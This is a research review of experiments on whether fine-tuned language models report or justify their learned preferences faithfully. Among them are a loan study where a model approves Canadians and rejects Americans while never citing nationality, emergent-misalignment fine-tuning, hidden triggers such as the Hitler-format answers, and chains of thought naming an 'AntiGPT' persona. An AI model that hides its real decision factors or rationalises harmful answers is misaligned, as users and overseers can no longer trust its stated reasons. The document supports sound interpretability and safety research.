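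Another limit is that the models report the preferences of a character, Macbeth. His taste in condos is a hidden rule linked to a name, like the functions in *Connecting the Dots*. The models may have learned it as a fact about him, which they could report without examining how they themselves decide. The researchers used characters partly because developers often train models to deny having preferences of their own. They have since said that similar experiments without characters gave similar results, but gave no figures.

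Plunkett and colleagues call their requests for weights "introspection prompts", but say they are agnostic about whether introspection explains the models' accuracy. Fine-tuning may have separately taught the models to choose in a certain way and to describe that way of choosing correctly. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who both worked on the paper, later discussed this problem as "causal bypassing". According to the summary in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, they argue that most tests cannot rule out that an intervention produces accurate self-reports without going through the internal state being reported.

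A model might report its preferences by drawing on the process that makes its choices or on a separately stored description. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know what the model's choices depend on today, but it matters more if the model is trained again. Retraining could change the choices without changing a separate description, and the model would then give an outdated account with no sign that anything was wrong. Work from July 2025 onwards uses rank-1 adapters and steering vectors to test whether choices and self-reports share an internal representation.

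### Replication in open models

David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau repeated the experiment on two families of open models in October 2026. Plunkett took part in both studies, so the replication is not fully independent, but it used different models and training code. The results, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show that a model can learn the choices well and still be unable to report them.

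Atkinson and colleagues first trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on choices for 100 characters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between the weights reflected in their choices and the intended ones. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new weights. The 4-billion and 8-billion models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers offer a speculative account involving the model's later layers but say the result remains unexplained.

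Before any training, every model except the smallest reported its weights better than chance. The researchers suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports, so the two agreed. Training on random preferences then broke this agreement because the choices changed faster than the reports. This fits the idea that a model keeps describing its old preferences for a while after it stops acting on them, but the study does not test that directly. Such a lag also can't fully explain the negative correlation, because old common-sense reports should be unrelated to random new weights, which would put the correlation near zero.

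In a run with better-tuned settings, the 32-billion-parameter model eventually caught up. After 1,000 training steps, or about 320 choices per character at 32 examples per step, its choices matched the intended weights at .82, but its reports matched its choices at only about .25. After 3,000 steps, or about 960 choices per character, its choices matched the weights at .92 and its reports matched its choices at .83. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that training a model on choices does little to teach it to report the preferences it learns.

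GPT-4o reached a correlation of .54 after training on only 50 choices per character, each seen three times. That figure is not directly comparable to the .83, because Plunkett and colleagues computed one correlation across all 500 attributes, while Atkinson and colleagues averaged the correlations computed for each character's five attributes.

Results were less consistent in Gemma-4, the second model family. Across 15 training configurations on a small and a large model, only runs on the large one (31 billion parameters) combined good choices (a correlation of at least .9) with good reports (at least .8). In every other run with good choices, the reports scored .3 or less. Reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, whereas in Qwen3 they had lagged behind and then caught up. So whether the same model, trained on the same task, learns to describe its preferences can depend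 on settings such as the learning rate.

Atkinson and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched on, though they had trained it without reasoning. In this single run, its reports agreed fairly well with its choices throughout training, with no early collapse. Reasoning may improve the reports, but early in training the agreement could also arise because reasoning pulls the choices back towards common sense.

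### Training on values, with choices as the only measure

Developers train models to give acceptable answers about values, but not about details like Macbeth's ceilings, and a model's statements about its values may already disagree with its choices before any fine-tuning. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred from thousands of forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

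In their February 2025 paper, they also trained a model on choices about values. They began with 373 possible outcomes, such as "You receive $500,000" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which of two outcomes was preferable. To get target answers, they simulated a citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and each one voted. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions to match the votes.

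The training was a soft version of bare-choice training, in which the target is a probability for each letter. If p is the share of citizens who prefer option A, the loss on a question is

L = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

When all six citizens prefer A, p is 1 and this becomes the ordinary loss on the letter "A". When four of the six prefer A, the loss is lowest if the model gives A a probability of two-thirds.

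On 2,550 held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A map of its policy preferences, again based only on its policy choices, also showed less political bias. The experiment therefore shows that training on letters can shift a model's choices about values, including in new comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues did not ask the model to explain its choices. Their closest test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. They checked whether it named the option that its forced choices ranked highest, and ignored any reasons it gave. The model named that option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. They read this as the model mostly keeping its tendency to act on its preferences, though the drop might also mean that the new preferences carry over less well to free text.

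This model's reasons would be especially interesting because its training loss included a second term, which penalized changes to its internal activations on a large set of ordinary instructions and responses. The researchers added this penalty to preserve the model's general abilities, but it might also have kept its explanations close to what they were before, which would favour old-value justifications. Before this fine-tuning, the model disagreed with the assembly's majority on roughly 680 of the held-out questions. Researchers could ask both versions of the model to explain their answers to those questions, where training had the most to change.

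### The missing test of free-text reasons

The search for this report found no study in which researchers fine-tune a model on bare choices about values, ask it to justify new choices in its own words, and sort the reasons it gives, though a fuller search might find one. Several studies include part of this design.

*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B to give moral judgments directly, alongside versions that first write out a moral principle, a rule of thumb or both. This setup would suit a comparison of the justifications given by models trained with and without reasons, but the paper reports only a comparison of benchmark performance.

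*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses a framework called MoralLens to classify models' moral reasoning as consequentialist (appealing to outcomes) or deontological (appealing to duties or rules). The models are asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and why. They are prompted rather than fine-tuned on choices, so the results cannot show what such training does. But applying the same classification before and after training on bare answers could detect a model that switches to saving the larger group and still appeals to duty.

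*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) contains the closest measurement. After the model makes each choice, such as whether to recommend IBM or Fujitsu to a business, the researchers ask it why, using one of five phrasings. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sorts each answer by whether it cites the model's constitution (a written statement of how it should behave), benefits to America, or some other reason.

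They compared three models whose constitutions differed in the motivation they gave for the rules. The model that had learned the rules as an assignment cited its constitution, and the one that had learned them as serving American interests cited those interests. The third had learned the rules with no motivation attached and mostly gave other reasons. It began citing benefits to America for its American choices only after a later stage of reinforcement learning based on the constitution.

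All three models learned from written rules, so none had to infer a deciding factor from letters alone. The third model's answers suggest that when training supplies a rule without a motive, a model will often give a reason that did not come from that training. A study of bare choices would need to split the "other" category, which could contain both substitute and old-value justifications.

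## Spring 2025: loan decisions whose stated reasons omit the deciding factor

In *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi and colleagues, spring 2025), a language model learned to approve loans for Canadians and reject them for Americans, but it never gave nationality as a reason. Unlike *Utility Engineering*, the experiment had a known deciding factor and recorded reasons in the model's own words. The model was trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning, so it wrote reasoning throughout its training. The researchers used only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They call the work preliminary and incomplete, and say it falls short of publication standards.

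### Learning to favour Canadians

The researchers generated short descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan that listed each person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Incomes ran from $50,000 to $65,000. Expenses were usually within $2,000 of income, so most applicants had a small surplus or deficit. About half were Canadian and half American, and nationality was unrelated to their finances.

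The instructions told the model to act as a loan officer whose main goal was to judge whether the applicant would repay. It had to write its reasoning and then "approve" or "reject". A response could earn up to 0.5 points for its format, 0.5 for a valid verdict and 2 for the correct verdict, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The reward therefore conflicted with the instructions. Training used the same algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with eight responses per applicant.

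The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its verdict followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. A rule favouring Americans instead gave essentially the same results.

GPT-4o-mini then labeled each response for whether it mentioned nationality and whether, going by the response alone, the verdict depended on it. Nationality came up in 43.9% of responses, mostly in an opening summary of the applicant's details, compared with 42.8% before training. No response explicitly gave nationality as a reason.

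### One deficit, two readings

Arditi and colleagues gave the trained model two applications that differed in one word. Both described a 65-year-old male administrator with a bachelor's degree who earned $63,265 and spent $64,355. The applicant was Canadian in one and American in the other.

| Fact in both applications | Reasoning for the Canadian | Reasoning for the American |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $1,090 more than he earns | A minor concern | Possible financial strain, high risk of default |
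| Wants to borrow $5,000 | Small compared with his income | A significant portion of his income |
| Is 65 | Not mentioned | May soon retire |
| Has a stable job and a degree | Signs of creditworthiness | Not mentioned |
| Verdict | Approve | Reject |

Neither response is an updated justification, because neither names nationality. Both appeal to the applicant's ability to repay but apply that principle differently. If the model already judged loans by ability to repay, both are old-value justifications. But the instructions also told it to consider repayment, so it may have cited the principle for that reason. The supporting facts look more like substitutes, since the model picked one man's job and degree but the other man's age. A study that sorts each response into one category would need a rule for cases like this, where new details support an old principle.

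The applicants' finances also made the old principle easy to keep. In the hypothetical lending case, ability to repay would have ruled out the new choice. Here, a deficit of $1,090 on an income of $63,265 can justify either approval or rejection. An American with $30,000 to spare each year would have been a harder test, but the dataset contained no such applicant. Experiments from October 2025 onwards compared models' choices with stated principles that allow fewer choices.

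Either response would probably seem reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are read side by side. Arditi and colleagues note that an auditor could easily catch this particular bias by comparing approval rates, provided they knew to compare Canadians with Americans.

### Whether the reasoning makes the decision

The model's verdict could have depended directly on the word "Canadian" rather than on its written reasoning. To test this, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model give its verdict again after the same reasoning. None of the verdicts would change if they came entirely from the reasoning, and all would flip if they came entirely from the application.

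About 85% stayed the same. After readers of the post suggested variations, one of the researchers ran two more versions.

| Reasoning kept | Model can add reasoning | Verdicts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | No | about 85% |
| All of it | Yes | 75% |
| First half (about 150 tokens) | Yes | about 37% |

If none of the old reasoning were kept, the figure should be about 1%, because the model would write new reasoning to suit the new nationality. So even half of the old reasoning substantially affected the verdict. When the model could continue, it sometimes added a sentence that reversed its argument and then reached the verdict that matched the new nationality.

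One commenter objected that the test does not show that the model decides by reasoning. The commenter argued that the model settles on a verdict as soon as it reads the nationality, writes an excuse for it, and then gets the verdict from the excuse because that is easier than finding one word in a long prompt. The commenter expected that with longer training or noisier reasoning, the model would stop depending on the excuse and learn to rely on the nationality, which always indicates the right verdict.

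The researcher agreed with this explanation of the mechanism and adopted the term "reliable cache" for the reasoning. He replied that the study aimed to observe what models learn in this setting, and that this model could have learned to ignore its reasoning but did not. Nobody in the exchange tested the prediction about longer training. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with a near-verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay on time. This makes the 85% less impressive and the half-length result more informative.

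Both sides of this dispute accept that nationality shaped the reasoning. In a related 2025 experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the nationality and then decide based on that version. It learned to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and the others unfavourably. Arditi and colleagues think their own model's reasoning encodes nationality in a similar hidden way.

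The swap test therefore doesn't measure whether a justification names the deciding factor. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats chain of thought as faithful when the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning. The loan model is fairly faithful by that definition, since most of its verdicts follow what it wrote. But its reasoning would mislead an applicant who wanted to know why the bank had turned him down.

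### Factors a lender could openly cite

Qwen had already been trained to be a well-behaved assistant, which may have made it less likely to cite nationality openly. Arditi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. They consider these results more preliminary because it is often unclear whether a response uses a factor or only lists it.

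The model learned every rule except one that favoured applicants with only a high school degree. For most rules, it mentioned the relevant factor about as often as before fine-tuning, though mentions of gender rose from about 75% to about 98%. It used the factor as a reason slightly more often for some rules and slightly less often for others. Reluctance to cite protected characteristics cannot fully explain this, because even for education and occupation, which a loan officer could mention without embarrassment, the stated reasons seldom reflected how completely the decisions now depended on them.

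A correlation measured before training predicted the direction of these shifts. For each rule, the researchers recorded whether each of the original model's responses used the factor and whether its verdict happened to be correct under the rule. Let a be the number of responses that used the factor and were correct, b the number that used it and were wrong, c the number that did not use it and were correct, and d the number that did neither. The phi coefficient is

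φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose, in an invented example, that 30 of 100 responses cite the applicant's degree and 20 of those are correct, while 35 of the other 70 are correct. Then φ = (20 × 35 − 10 × 35) / √(30 × 70 × 55 × 45), or about 0.15. Citing the degree goes with earning the reward 67% of the time instead of 50%, so training should make it more common. In the study, factors with a positive φ tended to be cited more after training, and factors with a negative φ less.

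This pattern follows from the algorithm, which can only strengthen what the model already writes. As Arditi and colleagues point out, if the model never cites nationality, there is nothing to strengthen. Before training, though, the model presumably varied in how harshly it judged a small deficit. Lenient responses ended in approval, which earned more reward when the applicant was Canadian, while harsh ones ended in rejection, which earned more when the applicant was American. Training could then have taught the model to be lenient or harsh according to nationality without ever citing it as a reason. The small shifts also make sense, because once all eight responses to an applicant are correct, none beats the group average on its verdict, and training no longer favours one set of reasons over another.

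If so, outcome-only training could improve or worsen stated reasons, depending on which reasons happen to accompany correct answers. Later results go in both directions. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), rewarding only the final answer raised the share of rationales grounded in the image from 61.5% to 67.6%. *RFEval* (2026), which tests faithfulness by intervening on a model's reasoning, reports lower scores for models trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning than for versions with supervised fine-tuning alone. MiMo-7B scored 46 with reinforcement learning and 60 without it, and Olmo-3-7B scored 51 and 61. The two studies measure different things, so their figures cannot be combined.

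Net income was the exception in the loan study because the model often cited it. But one rule perversely approved applicants who spent more than they earned and rejected those with money left over. The trained model rejected a man with a $90 surplus, saying it left so little room for debt, and called another applicant's $940 deficit "not significant". The judge counted both responses as acknowledging the factor because they used net income as a reason.

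Each response names the right factor but gets its direction wrong. Someone who believed the first explanation would expect a slightly poorer applicant to do worse, but under this rule that applicant would get the loan. The judge read responses one at a time and could not detect the contradiction, so Arditi and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how faithful the reasoning is. An updated justification should name the right factor and also help a reader predict what happens when that factor changes.

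### Training on the decision alone

The loan result does not carry over directly to bare-choice training. Qwen had thousands of chances to practise arguing for the new verdicts, whereas a model trained only on the words "approve" and "reject" gets no such practice. If a user then asks that model to reason before deciding, it may weigh the deficit as it did before training and reach its old verdict. If the user asks for reasons after the verdict, the model has to justify a decision that its old way of reasoning might not support.

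*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) gives some idea of what happens when such a model reasons first. Mendi and Bent trained models to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, for example to correct a mistake. The models read the conversation so far and answered with one symbol for "speak" or another for "stay silent". This is bare-choice training because the symbol was the only training target. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can answer immediately or write a chain of thought first, so the researchers could test the same weights both ways.

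Speaking was the right choice in only about 13% of the dataset, so they scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and staying silent. A model that never spoke would score a little under 0.5.

| Macro-F1 | Answers immediately | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on decisions | 0.620 | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 0.104 | 0.494 |
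| Qwen3-30B, trained on decisions | 0.713 | 0.562 |

Both models needed to reason before training but did better without reasoning afterwards. When it answered immediately, the trained 8-billion-parameter model spoke at 28% of the moments that called for silence. When it reasoned first, it spoke at 62% of them, compared with 23% for the original model reasoning first. The trained model's reasoning therefore neither led to the decisions it made when answering immediately nor restored the original model's decisions.

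Mendi and Bent conclude that this kind of training damages the reasoning that makes a model open to inspection. The results from their larger model only partly support this. When it reasoned first, it scored higher after training than before (0.562 against 0.494), although the researchers tested the original on just 200 examples. In both models, the choice depended heavily on whether the model wrote reasons before making it.

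They also tried to predict the decision from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. For the original model, when it was about to reason, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.664 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), barely above the 0.631 achievable from the conversation's text alone. For the trained model, when it was about to answer immediately, the AUROC was 0.997, which is unsurprising because the next token was the decision. This does not show that the trained model's decision is also settled when it is about to reason, and the gap between 28% and 62% suggests that reasoning can still change the outcome.

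Mendi and Bent did not check whether the decision-trained model's reasoning included the factors its decisions depended on. Checking this would have been difficult because they took their training labels from a dataset of varied conversations and had not planted a deciding factor.

### When the reasoning disappears

A model may also stop writing out its reasons before it answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry questions. This was not bare-choice training, because the targets contained a short explanation and an answer, but the targets left out the separate block in which such models normally reason. The share of chemistry responses with a complete reasoning block fell to 0% in two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%.

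Fine-tuning reduced how often the models reasoned much more than it reduced their ability to reason. On school maths problems, which were not in the training data, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B wrote complete reasoning only 60% of the time under its default format. When it did, it got 98% of the problems right, compared with 80% overall. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a similar result on an arithmetic task. After about five updates of answer-only training, three models skipped their usual reasoning half the time, but they still solved between 73% and 76% of the problems when the researchers opened the reasoning block for them.

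Twist and colleagues prevented much of the loss of reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block into each training example and excluding that block from the training loss, so that the model was not trained to leave it empty. This worked well for three of the models and less well for Olmo-3-7B. Researchers studying justifications after bare-choice training could use the same method. Otherwise they may have to force the model to reason, and should report how often it gave no reasons without being forced.

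Models that still write out their reasoning after fine-tuning may rely on it less for their answers. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three older models on answers alone, without reasoning, to medical and reading-comprehension questions. They then cut each chain of thought short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Llama-3-8B generally did so more often after fine-tuning, which suggests that the later steps mattered less. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. In one printed example, the fine-tuned Llama filled at least seven numbered steps with versions of a single sentence about the patient's eye being a serious condition. Its reasoning had become too poor to count as any of the three kinds of justification.

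Stated reasons shift more readily when the training data contain written reasons. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on rules of conduct rewritten to favour cheating and self-interest. On new dilemmas, the fine-tuned models justified concealment by its benefits to themselves or the user, whereas the original models had appealed to safety and openness. The training data included thousands of examples of the new reasons, so this result is only weak evidence about models trained on verdicts alone.

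Researchers could settle part of the question by training a model on the loan dataset's verdicts alone. They would need to ask for reasons before and after the verdict, and include applicants whose finances clearly contradict the rule. They could also ask directly how much nationality affected the verdict, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their five attributes, because a model might report the bias only when asked about it specifically.

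## 2025: narrow training answers and the values a model professes

The loan study tested for its planted rule only in loan decisions, but training on a narrow task can also change what a model says about unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model endorsed extreme views, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad outputs.

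These studies trained models to produce code, prose or numbers rather than a letter, so none of them used bare-choice training in the strict sense. Most also measured opinions and advice, not justifications. They are relevant because the values the models professed changed even though some of the training data stated no values.

### Insecure code and its controls

The training data paired about 6,000 requests for Python help with responses that contained a vulnerability. The user never asked for insecure code, and the assistant never warned about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team then asked the model open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for, and had another model score the answers.

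On eight such questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked those eight because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Wording the prompts to resemble coding tasks raised the rate on the original eight from 20% to 65%.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets.

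| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Flawed code | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Sound code | No |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same flawed code | No |

The insecure and educational datasets have identical targets, so the difference in professed values must come from the prompts. Betley and colleagues suggested that it takes a malicious motive to explain flawed code passed off as ordinary help, but not flawed code written for a class.

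The educational models learned to write insecure code without picking up the values. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they wrote it about as often as models trained on the original data. This counts against the explanation that they learned less because a model asked for flawed code will probably write it anyway, which leaves the training little to change.

The innocent reason did not remove the effect completely. Dubiński and colleagues, who include four of the original researchers, repeated the training on the newer GPT-4.1 and put the usual questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials. The educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this prompt and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero in both cases. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

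In bare-choice training, then, the prompts can influence a model's professed values even if the targets contain no reasons. In the hypothetical lending case, a prompt might mention that the lender wants to support long-standing residents. The target letters would be the same with or without that sentence, but the model might come to explain them differently. Researchers therefore need to control the reasons in both prompts and targets.

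### How bare the training answers were

The datasets in this literature range from lists of numbers to paragraphs of advice.

| Training data | Example of a target | Reasons in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | A list of numbers | None |
| Biographical answers | "Wagner", as a favourite composer | None |
| Unpopular tastes | A fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos | None, but the model describes itself |
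| Insecure code | A function with a hidden flaw | None stated, though the flaw may imply intent |
| Bad advice | A false claim about who can donate blood | Claims, and often arguments |

Number sequences are the training data closest to bare choices. The original paper included the Evil Numbers dataset, which Dubiński and colleagues cite as an early case of conditional misalignment, their term for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. A model trained on those numbers would pass a test of ordinary questions and show its new tendencies only when a question resembled the training prompts.

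In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a "student" model trained on number sequences from a "teacher" model that loves a particular animal can come to prefer that animal too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares students whose teachers loved or hated something. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite animal in 9% of answers, and students of crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite colour in 65%. When the teachers hated owls or crimson, the figures were 0% and 3%. These students still gave the hated item a higher probability than the untrained model did, so the numbers had passed on the topic as well as some of the attitude.

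*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in two Llama models. The comparison with bare choices is also imperfect, because a sequence of numbers carries many more bits of information than a choice between A and B, which carries at most one, and because a stated favourite is a self-description rather than a justification.

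The biographical answers come from a later study by Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 short answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's life but were each harmless on their own. All 90 questions included an instruction to answer in an unusual format. When Dubiński and colleagues asked such models their name and requested that format, 31% of the replies were "Hitler". About 11% of answers to the usual open-ended questions were misaligned, but the models behaved normally without the special format. This is out-of-context reasoning, as in *Connecting the Dots*, but here the inference also changed the values the model expressed.

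Training on bad advice is much less informative about bare choices, because the training answers already contain the kind of text a justification would use. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and correct advice caused none. They attribute the gap between incorrect advice and code to how they generated the data, not to anything special about code.

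Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to separate form from content by rewriting advice and tastes as code, and code as advice. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, but the rewriting may also have changed the content. In their printed example, the original target is only code with a flawed security check, while the advice version also gives a reason not to fix the flaw, calling the fix "unnecessary fussiness".

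The experiments with numbers and short answers provide most of the evidence that training on answers without reasons can change what a model professes. In both cases, the harmful effects depended on the question resembling the training data.

### What the models wrote in their reasoning

None of the open-ended questions was about why a model had written flawed code. The closest evidence comes from models that reason before they answer.

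Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate responses. Before training, the model's chain of thought often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes named a different character, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona". Models rewarded for bad advice named such characters on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good advice.

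The persona sentence is franker than anything the loan model wrote about nationality. It is closer to a self-description partway through the reasoning than to an updated justification, because a persona is not a feature of the input that the model could weigh. Reinforcement learning may also have directly trained the model to write it. Researchers could test whether the sentence affects the answer by deleting it and letting the model continue.

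The result was different when James Chua and colleagues (June 2025) fine-tuned models on harmful responses without reasoning, then switched reasoning on. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) write that the models downplay dangerous actions in their chain of thought, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes the same finding as rationalization of misbehaviour.

This setup is close to asking for reasons after bare-choice training, except that the model was trained on harmful responses instead of letters. A model that plays down a danger still uses safety as the standard for its answer, which resembles an old-value justification. If it instead cites a new benefit of the action, the justification is a substitute. A reader could not learn from either justification that training had made the model favour harmful answers.

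Howe and Carroll point out that a chain of thought could be faithful, in the sense that it accurately records how a model reached its answer, and still mislead if the reasoning was slanted towards that answer. Their experiments, and others since October 2025, examine this in models trained with reinforcement learning.

The two studies used different models, data and training methods, so comparing them doesn't establish that including reasoning in training leads a model to acknowledge a new character, or that omitting it leads to excuses. The loan model also doesn't fit that pattern, because its training included reasoning throughout and it never disclosed its rule.

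A model's self-description may also be more honest than its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models rated themselves as more harmful after this kind of fine-tuning, and less harmful again after further training realigned them.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested training data that included reasons. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a system prompt that presented the wrong answers as a game. One version of the data included reasoning that gave an innocent explanation for the error, such as that the user wanted an incorrect answer. Under the same system prompt, 3.1% of this model's answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with 6.3% for a model trained on the same answers without the reasoning.

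The innocent reasons may have helped in the same way as the educational requests. But an earlier answer-only dataset, which lacked even empty reasoning tags, had produced 18.4%, so the format or some other difference between the datasets mattered more than the reasons did.

### A new persona or several habits

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a shift of persona. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad outputs makes the model more likely to adopt the characters who would produce them, and so to behave like those characters in other ways.

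A simple model shows how this could account for the educational control. Let p(k) be the weight that the language model gives to character k. Then the probability of response y to prompt x is

p(y|x) = Σ_k p(k) p(y|x,k)

Training can raise this probability by moving weight towards characters who would probably write y. Suppose a malicious character starts with 1% of the weight and writes flawed code unasked 90% of the time, while a helpful character has the other 99% and does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a single example of unrequested flawed code raises the malicious character's weight to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a class, both characters might write it 90% of the time, so the malicious character's weight would stay at 1%.

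These figures are invented, and fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the same logic applies to training on answer letters. Training a model to choose B should shift its persona only if some characters would choose B more often than others. A rule that always picks the more selfish option is strong evidence of character, unlike a rule based on time at an address, which reveals little.

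Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after training on bad advice, then tested the top 1,000 as steering vectors. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This evidence is causal, but it comes from GPT-4o, whereas the chains of thought that named personas came from o3-mini.

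*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also favours a persona explanation. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a change confined to the training task. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), earlier work found that different fine-tuned models converge on a shared internal representation of misalignment.

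Li and colleagues dispute this, arguing that fine-tuning teaches behaviour that spreads to similar prompts and weakens as prompts become less similar. For 822 chatbot prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt were from its activations on the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

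They reasoned that a wholesale change of persona should not fade in this way. For comparison, they told untuned models to act evil, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08. But it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in another model. In Olmo, the evil prompt produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did.

Their other test is harder to reconcile with a single persona. When they took the misalignment direction from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead cut them to 1.3%. Wang and colleagues had found one feature that worked for both code and advice, but they used a different model and a different way of finding directions.

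Dubiński and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that a model can learn "conditional personas" that appear only in certain contexts. In the equation above, this means the weights p(k) depend on the prompt and become p(k|x). They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

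These explanations predict different justifications. If the persona has changed, the same character produces both the choices and the reasons, so the reasons should change too, even for choices unlike those in the training data. If training has added habits tied to particular prompts, a model could choose by its new rule but explain the choice by its old principles, because "Why did you choose B?" is unlike the training prompts. The rationalizations that Chua and colleagues found seem to fit the habit explanation better, while the named personas fit the persona explanation.

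A model that still justifies its choices by its old values after fine-tuning may have kept its old habit of explanation, or it may have adopted a malicious persona that hides its motives. Asking for reasons in several formats would help distinguish the two. If the model has learned a set of habits, its reasons should change most when the question resembles the training prompts, whereas the format should matter less if its persona has changed in general. A persona that appears only in some contexts would be harder to distinguish from a set of habits.

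### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then tried to reproduce it in 12 open models. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this criterion in both of their training runs. Three other models met it in one run.

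They also tracked the effect during training and found that by step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task with no significant loss of alignment. The misalignment came later, much as Qwen3-32B's reports of its preferences had lagged behind its choices. Justifications might also lag behind choices.

The broadest comparison so far is from November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, they computed

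Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.5. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data.
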